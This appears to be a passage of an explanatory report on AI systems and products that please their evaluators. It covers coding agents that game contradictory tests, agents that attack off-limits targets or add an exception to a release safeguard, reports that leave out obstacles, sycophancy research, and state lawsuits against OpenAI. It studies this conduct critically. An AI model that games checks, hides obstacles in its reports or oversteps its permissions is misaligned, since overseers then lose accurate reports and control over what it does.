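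Hospitals can receive money too. The news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The grant programme still exists, and one Louisiana health system received $755,000 in 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* reports. Its current criteria also cover areas such as patient experience and infrastructure, so the grant can't be treated as a payment for using AI. Two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, invested in Pieces shortly before its settlement. Any hospital that owns part of a vendor and buys from it has a reason to judge the product favourably.

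Even a hospital with no such ties may be unable to test the tools it buys. Wong and colleagues write that health systems often introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that hospitals need data scientists who can evaluate these models, just as they need clinicians who can adapt national treatment guidelines to local patients.

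A small hospital with the expertise to test a model may still have too few cases to do so reliably. Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If one of them found over that period that the model caught 60% of its cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the model caught half of its sepsis patients or nearly three-quarters of them.

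## Industrial systems and software agents

A software agent uses tools to carry out a task, for example by reading files and writing and running code. Two evaluators usually judge its work. One is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with expected values. The other is a customer, who reads the agent's final report and may check little else. An agent can pass the tests with code that doesn't follow the specification, and it can satisfy the customer with a report that leaves out what went wrong.

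Suppose an agent is writing a function to calculate postage for an online shop. Under the specification, orders over $50 ship free, but one faulty test requires a $4.99 charge on a $60 order. The agent could report the fault, or it could add a line that charges $4.99 whenever an order comes to exactly $60. With that line, every test would pass, but the shop would overcharge those customers.

### Tests that contradict the specification

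ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, deliberately creates this situation. According to *EPISTEME* (2026), it alters the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one set of 103 tasks, each task has one check that requires an incorrect value. In a second set of 103, each task has two checks that require different values for the same input. A program that follows the specification will therefore fail at least one check, and an honest agent should point out the faulty test.

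An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, so cheating is easy to count. A buyer who ranked agents by the number of tests passed would put the one that cheated most at the top.

An agent can cheat by editing the test file or by tailoring its code to the faulty test, as in the postage example. Tailoring is harder in the second set because a function that always returns the same output for the same input can't satisfy both checks. The agent would have to edit the tests or write a function whose output changes between calls.

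*EPISTEME* uses the benchmark to test whether a monitoring system can expose cheating. The agent declares what kind of action it is taking, and the system compares the declaration with the action's effects. The researchers ran all 206 tasks with two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Mistral Large 3. Each model had up to three attempts at each task and learned which tests had failed. The exposure rate counts the runs in which an agent admitted cheating or made a declaration that its actions contradicted. An agent could still avoid exposure by giving a plausible reason, such as "updating an outdated test".

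The closest figures for current commercial models come from a related experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which the agent could cheat by attacking forbidden computers. OpenAI selected the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into an authorised target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The researchers also planted easier targets that were off limits, including a software package server with a weakness that let an intruder steal the flag.

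At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. An evaluator who counted only captured flags could easily have preferred GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it cheated.

OpenAI penalises cheating in training on other tasks but had not trained the model on planted targets like these, so the zero result is some evidence that the training generalised. But Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the task might be deliberately impossible, and a model may behave unusually well when its reasoning identifies a possible test.

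Results from the UK AI Security Institute, published in the same document, are less reassuring. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Among other things, it tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Other models simulated all the tools, so Astra never had access to the real internet.

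The difference between 12% and 0.4% suggests that much of this behaviour depends on how the model interprets a vague instruction. This is encouraging for the few customers who can list everything they want to forbid.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

Contradictory tests also arise by accident, particularly when agents write them. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents turn written specifications into checks, then ran those checks on programs that satisfied the specification and programs that violated it. The agents' checks missed the violation on 18% to 35% of the 291 tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%. The best agents avoided both errors on only 63% of tasks.

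A test that rejects correct code recreates the dilemma in ImpossibleBench, where an agent chooses between reporting the fault and cheating. A company that has one agent write the tests and another write the code could therefore often create this dilemma unintentionally.

GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate for violations was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its false-alarm rate was also eight points higher, so the two were about equally reliable overall. If a vendor advertised only the detection rate, Sol would look clearly better.

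*SpecGuard* (2026) tries to find tests that contradict the request before an agent starts work, since such conflicts could lead the agent to cheat. It represents the request and the tests separately in formal terms and looks for a proof that they conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 8.1% of conflicts, while an AI judge missed 39.8%. The judge's result is a reason for caution about using one model to supervise another.

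Detection improved by 17 to 25 percentage points when the system could see both the original test and the corrupted one. Outside an experiment, a company usually has only the faulty test. Formal proof also can't settle cases in which the request doesn't cover the behaviour being tested. If the shop had said nothing about free postage, a test that expected $4.99 wouldn't contradict the specification, even if that wasn't what the shop wanted.

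### Reporting to a busy customer

Agents also write reports on their work, and many customers rely on these because they don't have time to inspect the work themselves. OpenAI tests whether models are honest in such reports. One evaluation counts false claims at the end of coding tasks, such as a model saying that it ran a check or is still working in the background. Another gives the model a question that normally requires a web search, disables the search tool, and records whether the model discloses the problem in its final answer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the coding test four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and the search test ten times as often.

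OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. For a more realistic estimate, it took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had both models produce a new final turn with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to grade the results:

| Monitor's verdict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
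|---|---|---|
| Lower severity (levels 1 and 2) | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| High severity (level 3) | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Misbehaviour was most often of low severity, such as overstating confidence or success. The lower-severity figures also cover other faults, so they don't mean that Astra exaggerated its success in one task out of seven.

In a high-severity case, a user asked Astra to release emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra added an exception to the release script and tried to use it. A customer who saw only that the changes had gone live would be satisfied, and might not learn that the safeguard now had an exception. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding to over-eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

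The improvement from Sol to Astra may be smaller than it looks, because the monitor judged the models by reading their reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the document that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The simulation was fairly realistic, though. When another model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

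### Obstacles left out of the report

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol in November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often left known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

Suppose a manager asks for total sales from twelve regional files and one file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and presents the total. The arithmetic is correct and every sentence in the report may be true, but the manager will think the figure covers the whole company.

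The Chinese technology publication GeekPark (极客公园) reports the card's figures in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra concealed obstacles such as missing files in 22.28% of cases, up from 11.09% for its predecessor, and the new Sol did so in 24.08%. When the search tool was broken, the rate of invented answers through the API rose from 7.58% to 23.00%. These percentages cover only tasks in which something had gone wrong, so the share of all tasks affected would be lower.

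The search result partly reverses the improvement OpenAI reported in September. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is lost, because the company has updated some of its evaluations and the September comparison was at maximum reasoning effort. Still, a buyer who tested GPT-6 Astra in October and switched to the new version in November could not assume that the new version's reports were as reliable.

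According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI ran the September honesty tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour. A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's API would presumably need to write and test similar instructions itself.

The benefit of an instruction varies with the model. In simulated office software, OpenAI measured how often agents caused harm, with and without a policy telling them when to ask for approval:

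| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but made much less difference to Astra, which had fewer to begin with. Both models still made some unauthorised transactions, even though every task had a safe way to finish.

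In all these cases, the evaluator-pleasing behaviour was the model's own, and nobody at OpenAI told it to hide a missing file. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach this habit if graders can't tell a complete job from one that only looks complete, but the tests don't establish its cause.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that stable scores on the other alignment tests are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. In a later post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

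Some evidence fits that impression. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second on a broad index of AI benchmarks, while several well-known developers disliked using it. One of them, Theo Browne, asked it to convert a large program, the TypeScript compiler, into another programming language. It ran for seven days without progress. Browne wanted a working compiler, but the model tried to reduce the program's size, which is easy to measure, and made it 56% slower. This is only one person's project, though, and a model can get stuck on the wrong goal even if no grader has rewarded it for pursuing that goal.

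### Plant operators and maintenance engineers

There is little published evidence on whether AI assistants in physical industry defer to their users in the same way. Researchers could test this with sensor records from machines that engineers later took apart, which would establish the cause of each fault. For example, an operator might tell the assistant that a pump is vibrating because of a misaligned coupling, when the cause was a worn bearing. Researchers could compare the assistant's diagnosis with those it gives when the operator offers no opinion and when the operator is right. The last case is needed to distinguish an assistant that resists wrong opinions from one that ignores all opinions.

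The closest evidence comes from the dental study, in which chatbots became much less accurate when a specialist suggested a wrong diagnosis. An industrial assistant might do better, because it can often ask for another sensor reading. It might also have better reason to defer to an operator who has run the same pump for ten years and knows things about it that aren't in any manual.

Predictive maintenance tools, which warn that a machine is about to fail, are hard to evaluate in a short trial because failures are rare, as are the events that matter in a hospital pilot. Suppose a factory tries such a tool on 200 pumps for three months and four of them fail. If the tool warned of three, it caught 75% of the failures, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

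Successful warnings are even harder to count. If the tool raises an alarm and a crew replaces the bearing, the pump keeps running whether or not the bearing was about to fail. Suppose the tool raises 20 alarms, only 3 of them justified, and a breakdown costs $50,000. A vendor that counts every alarm as a breakdown avoided will report savings of $1 million, when the true figure is $150,000. The factory could check which alarms were justified by examining the parts it removed, but that takes time, and the manager who approved the purchase may be happy with the larger number.

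The choice of test samples can have a similar effect in visual inspection, which uses cameras to find defective products. A system might catch 90% of defects and wrongly reject 1% of good parts. If the vendor demonstrates it on 500 defective parts and 500 good ones, 99% of the parts it rejects will be defective. On a production line where only 1 part in 200 is defective, the same system would reject about 145 of every 10,000 parts, and only 45 of those, or 31%, would be defective. Workers who keep finding good parts in the reject bin may start to ignore the system's rejections.

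These examples show how a pilot could mislead. To find out how often pilots do, researchers would need results from factories that the vendor did not choose, and records of what engineers found when they opened the machines. They would also need to compare the tool with each factory's ordinary maintenance schedule, because a tool that catches three failures adds nothing if routine inspections would have caught the same three.

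### Tesla's priority routes

A company can also improve its product mainly where influential people will see it. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had done this with Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. Electrek (2024) summarises the report, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. They said that Tesla meticulously scrutinised video from chief executive Elon Musk's cars, and that it gave data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers "VIP" treatment when finding and fixing problems.

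According to Notebookcheck, one employee said a team had been told to concentrate on routes around Twitter's San Francisco headquarters in 2022 and early 2023, about the time Musk bought the company. Others remembered labelling data from around the Tesla and SpaceX sites in Texas and California. A former employee quoted in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Prioritizing FSD Development for Elon Musk and Influencers* said it seemed "we were purposely making his car better".

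If these accounts are right, the evaluator-pleasing came from the people who directed the engineering and labelling. The software would drive better on streets where Tesla had collected and checked more data, without needing to recognise Musk. If a driver had to intervene once every 100 miles on the priority routes and once every 20 miles elsewhere, for example, someone who judged the software by influencers' videos would think it five times as reliable as most buyers would find it.

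Paying attention to these drivers can also have more innocent reasons. Influencers publish clear recordings of specific failures, which makes their reports unusually useful, and fixing a difficult junction in one city may help at similar junctions elsewhere. The employees' accounts don't show how much worse the software was on other roads. Outside testers could measure the difference on routes that Tesla had not chosen.

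### ShotSpotter and Evolv

SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, sells police forces a network of microphones that detects gunfire. The company guaranteed customers a minimum level of accuracy. At a 2017 trial in San Francisco, one of its forensic analysts testified that the sales and marketing department, not the engineers, had come up with the guarantee. The number was a commercial promise rather than a measurement, though it could still have been correct. The company's accuracy figures have also depended on police to report mistakes, so unreported false alarms count as correct detections.

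A more serious dispute concerns changes to individual alerts. In a Chicago murder case from 2020, the software first classified a sound as a firework, and a company employee reclassified it as a gunshot. Defence lawyers challenged the change, and prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence. The company denies altering alerts to suit the police and says human review of the software's classifications is a normal part of its service.

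Review of this kind can correct errors, so a changed label doesn't by itself show that anyone was trying to please the police. If anyone was, it was the staff, because the software's original label would not have helped the prosecution. A fair test would have reviewers classify recordings without knowing what the police believed had happened.

Evolv sells weapons scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of falsely claiming that its scanners could detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The complaint described a school where the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

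Those two failures are connected because a more sensitive setting catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops and binders. A scanner can therefore do well on either half of the claim by doing badly on the other. A school that saw one demonstration at a low setting and another at a high one could believe both halves.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned past marketing language, not the system's ability to improve security. In the commission's account, too, the problem was the company's marketing, not scanners that had learned to please people.

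## What reduces evaluator-pleasing

Vendors can train models to resist pressure and withhold those that don't. Users can ask better questions, buyers can test the systems they buy, and courts can hold vendors liable for harm. Researchers have measured the effects of training and instructions fairly often, but there is much less evidence on purchasing rules and lawsuits.

### Training models to hold their ground

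One training remedy uses synthetic examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. In a method Wei and colleagues published in 2023, invented users hold random opinions about true and false statements, and the model learns to judge each statement on its merits. Vendors can produce such examples cheaply because the method needs no human raters.

Anthropic has used synthetic training data to reduce sycophancy in commercial models. In April 2026 it published a study of about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Synthetic training data then roughly halved sycophancy in conversations about relationships in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and reduced it on other subjects too. If the halving applies to the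 25% rate, about one relationship conversation in eight would still be sycophantic. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and Ye and colleagues say that independent evaluation is still needed.

A second method, consistency training, trains the model on its own answers. The model answers a neutral question, and that answer becomes the training target for the same question with a user's opinion added. This doesn't require a set of correct answers, but the model also learns to repeat its own mistakes, and it could learn to ignore users who give it new and correct information.

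Vendors can also steer a model by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity while it runs. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who steered agreement and praise independently. A vendor could therefore reduce false agreement and leave earned compliments alone, but it would need separate remedies and tests for agreement and praise. Customers who reach a model only through an API can't steer it this way.

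Ye and colleagues write that several targeted methods have shown promise "without disrupting other model behaviors". One of their two examples is the agreement penalty, which Shapira and his co-authors derived mathematically but did not test. Researchers who have looked for side effects have often found that a less sycophantic model also rejects valid corrections more often.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Suppose training cuts a model's acceptance of wrong corrections from 60% to 20%, but also cuts its acceptance of valid ones from 90% to 60%. These are its mistakes per 100 corrections:

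| Users who are right | Mistakes before training | Mistakes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 26 |
| 50% | 35 | 30 |
| 70% | 25 | 34 |

The training helps only if fewer than about 57% of users' corrections are valid. A vendor that tests only with wrong corrections would report a large improvement regardless of how many corrections are valid in real use. The same model could also be better for anxious beginners and worse for experts, whose corrections are right more often.

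### Warmth and the choice of training stage

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Such training can also reduce accuracy, according to the paper's title. Companies that sell companionship or emotional support have a reason to train for warmth, and many of their users are likely to be vulnerable.

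Warmth and honesty can coexist to some extent. In FIGS, GPT-6 Astra gave in to users almost as rarely as Grok 4.6 did but was much less cold. A vendor that measured both sycophancy and coldness could look for training that reduces one without increasing the other.

Vendors also have to choose which stage of training to correct. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference learning, including RLHF, is the primary cause of sycophancy. But in later tests on three small open models, most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training. If commercial models are similar, cleaning up the preference data alone would leave most of the problem in place.

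Another reason to deal with sycophancy early is that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions can go on to seek reward in more strategic ways. Denison and colleagues found this in 2024, and also found that standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent it. They trained models on a deliberate sequence of tasks, so their experiments show that this can happen but not how often it does in products.

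### Release rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had warned against an assistant that says yes to everything since May 2024, before the company released the sycophantic update of April 2025. In February 2025 the company added that an assistant should be "a firm sounding board" and should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. No release test checked whether the model followed these rules, so they did not stop the update.

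After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behavioural problems, including deception and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would act on testers' impressions as well as on numbers. This addresses the failure in April, when managers overrode their testers' misgivings, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 although its own tests had found that the model concealed obstacles about twice as often as its predecessor. Testing and publishing the result is much better than not testing, and a vendor may reasonably accept a setback in one area for gains elsewhere. But a worse score for deception evidently does not block a launch by itself, which suggests that vendors still have a lot of discretion over what they release.

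GPT-5 was OpenAI's first major model after the promise. In August 2025, the company reported that on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. Yet Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers personal advice. Both results can be correct, since a model can learn to resist a false claim while still accepting a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. OpenAI's 2026 models compare well with competitors on FIGS, where Gemini 3.8 Flash failed more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. But FIGS differs too much from the tests used on GPT-5 to show how far OpenAI has improved since then.

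Anthropic's published rules put more emphasis on the relationship with the user. The January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude lists flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as behaviour that people often see as corrosive. Ye and colleagues conclude that OpenAI treats sycophancy mainly as a failure to inform, while Anthropic treats it mainly as a failure of character. In their reading, neither company clearly covers implicit sycophancy, such as leaving out evidence against a user's view.

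One-sided facts may matter more than flattery. In a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A vendor might therefore be able to remove the one-sided facts without making the chatbot much less enjoyable. A release test that checked only for excessive praise would miss them.

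Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, lists questions that would reveal whether such rules have any effect. The questions cover who authorises a release, whether sycophancy counts in staff performance measures, and whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when user numbers or daily messages rise. An executive who would lose a bonus by delaying a popular model has a personal reason to discount a tester's vague unease. Other questions cover how companies keep measures of accuracy separate from measures of satisfaction, and whether they have run A/B tests of more and less sycophantic versions to see which kept more users. Companies can ignore these questions unless someone with legal powers asks them.

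### Instructions and neutral questions

Users can reduce sycophancy themselves by keeping their opinion out of the question. A manager who writes "I think we should move the warehouse to Leeds, don't you agree?" shows the assistant which answer would please them. They could instead ask, "What are the main arguments for and against moving the warehouse to Leeds?" The manager can mention their preference afterwards and see whether the assessment changes.

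Leaving the user's opinion out of the prompt takes no extra work, and the dental study suggests that it could matter a lot. But an opinion sometimes contains useful information. If the manager prefers Leeds because a major customer is about to move there, the assistant needs to know about the customer. The safest approach is to give the assistant the facts without the conclusion.

Asking for criticism is less reliable. An assistant that tries to satisfy every request may invent faults in a sound plan because the user asked for some, which is also evaluator-pleasing. A user can check for this by submitting work that an expert has already judged good. Asking the assistant to compare two drafts without saying who wrote them avoids requesting praise or criticism.

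Standing instructions to put accuracy first had large effects in FIGS and in Naveed and Fain's study. They also made Gemini 3.8 Flash much colder and left Naveed and Fain's participants less satisfied, so users who would benefit from such an instruction may switch it off. In MedPRESS, a model instructed against sycophancy often still gave in, only later.

An organisation can set the instruction centrally so that users can't switch it off. It should then test the instruction with users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

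### Safeguards for buyers

External validation has the strongest record of any purchasing safeguard, at least for medical software. It showed that Epic had overstated the accuracy of its first sepsis model and later confirmed the company's figures for the revised one. Outside scrutiny may have encouraged Epic to be more careful, though the company had also adopted a better definition of sepsis.

A buyer can run a small version of this test for sycophancy. The buyer would take 200 questions from its own files, with answers it has since confirmed, and ask each one in three separate conversations, once neutrally, once with a wrong suggestion and once with a right one. If the model follows 20% of the wrong suggestions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a model that rarely follows wrong suggestions from one that often does.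 Most of the expense is in confirming the answers, since the 600 conversations cost little to run.

Buyers with few cases can pool them. A small hospital with 50 sepsis cases can measure a model's detection rate only to within about 13 percentage points, but ten such hospitals together could measure it to within about 4. However, the pooled result would be an average, and Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another.

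Outcome-based contracts pay the vendor for results instead of use. Suppose a shop pays a vendor $1 for every customer enquiry its chatbot resolves, and counts an enquiry as resolved when the customer stops replying. Out of 10,000 customers, 8,000 stop replying, but 2,000 of those contact the shop again within a week because the answer was wrong. The shop has paid $8,000 for at most 6,000 solved problems, and the vendor has no reason to improve the other 2,000 answers. If the shop paid only after a week without further contact, it would not pay for those 2,000 answers, but it would still pay for customers who gave up and went elsewhere.

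How well contracts of this kind work depends on the outcome they reward. Vendors of the insurers' software described earlier were also paid for an outcome, which was lower spending on care. Vendors may charge more to accept delayed payment, because an outcome can depend on things they don't control, and they may avoid the hardest cases.

Evaluators have incentives too. The Texas settlement lets Pieces Technologies support its accuracy figures by hiring an independent auditor, but a vendor that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A group of buyers could instead choose the auditor and either split the cost or charge each tested vendor a fee. Georgetown Law asks which independent third parties can examine a system for sycophancy before release. Early access would let an evaluator find problems before customers do, but the evaluator would then depend on the vendor's goodwill for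 future access.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Since June 2026, American states have begun to demand some of the answers that Georgetown Law's list asks for. Sycophancy figures in these cases to very different degrees:

| 2026 | Action against OpenAI | Role of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues over deceptive marketing and public nuisance | Part of the case that ChatGPT is unreliable |
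| 12 June | 42 states demand documents | One of the listed topics |
| 14 October | Eight states sue over claims about safety | Alleged method of winning users' trust |
| November | California sues over cyberattacks by AI agents | Not the subject |

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, warning that developers might be liable for chatbot answers that encourage crimes, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI遭美国多州检察长联合调查 官方回应* (2026).

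The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for health care and running a farm, without disclosing in those advertisements that it can be wrong. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory lets it reinforce whatever users have told it, and it seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint's evidence of sycophancy includes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because many questions, such as whether ChatGPT can shorten a paragraph, deserve a yes.

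New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the June subpoena for the 42 states, Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's topics, which include advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors and older people, and "model sycophancy". Records on retention and sycophancy could help settle whether OpenAI chose the April 2025 update because it brought users back. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the states have found wrongdoing. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would respond "constructively", according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

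The October suits make the most direct claim about evaluator-pleasing. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to build trust by being agreeable, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, so the outcome may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product.

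OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants industry-wide rules. It may also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that the people harmed were already in crisis. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

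OpenAI itself said that the April 2025 update was too sycophantic and could encourage impulsive actions. The states still have to prove their allegations that the company made ChatGPT agreeable in order to exploit people, and that this agreeableness caused particular deaths. Reports that users' return rates influenced the choice of the April update may help the states' case, but a company can want people to return without intending to deceive them.

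The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI's models often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks, which resembles the cheating in agent tests more than flattery. It also says that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. When other states raised the July attack in October, OpenAI said it was reviewing its models' behaviour and had found no other comparable incident. California alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks.

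### How liability could change a vendor's decision

Without liability, a vendor loses money from a harmful answer mainly when customers discover the harm and leave. A court can make the vendor pay even if most customers stay. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading the public about children's safety, and a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million. If a more agreeable chatbot would earn a vendor an extra $100 million, the expected loss from a similar judgment would exceed that gain once the chance of such a judgment passed about 11%.

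The threat of a penalty can change a model only if it comes before the vendor decides how that model will behave. Florida sued over GPT-4o's behaviour ten months after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so a penalty could not have changed that model. The penalty could still influence later models, particularly if executives might have to pay personally.

Vendors can also respond to consumer-protection law by promising less, which is cheaper than improving the product. A deception case depends on the difference between what a company said and what it sold, and either change reduces that difference. If OpenAI added prominent warnings to its advertisements, buyers would know more, but ChatGPT would be just as sycophantic. The eight states are therefore also asking the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works.

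Liability could give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend fewer tests, because a company's own tests may become evidence that it knew about a problem. Vendors could also respond by making models colder and more stubborn than users need, because lawsuits tend to follow dramatic harm from agreement, such as encouragement of a delusion. Someone who gave up a good idea because a chatbot wrongly contradicted them is much less likely to sue.

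### Regulating a contested word

New York's A10379, a bill on chatbot features for minors, defines sycophancy by its likely effect on a user's autonomy or decisions, much as the two California bills do. Experimental results are of little help in applying such a definition, because the effects found so far differ by task and by type of sycophancy.

Expert witnesses might not settle whether an AI system was sycophantic, because two honest experts could easily give a court opposite answers about the same conversation. In Ye and colleagues' survey, a single expert's ratings of which behaviours are sycophantic had a reliability of only 0.18. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, a panel of two would reach about 0.31, and it would take 18 experts to reach 0.8.

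Legislators could instead name a behaviour that experts agree on and testers can count, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects without evidence. That rule would be far easier to enforce, but it would miss most of what the states complain about. A chatbot that comforts a deluded user, accepts the delusion as a premise and never mentions a doctor may not break the rule, because it never gave a correct answer to abandon.

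A disclosure rule would avoid some of this difficulty. It could require vendors to publish their results on several specified tests before each release, including tests in which the user is right, and leave buyers to decide which failures matter to them. Vendors would then have a reason to train for those tests, just as they have a reason to train for Arena, so the regulator would need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly.
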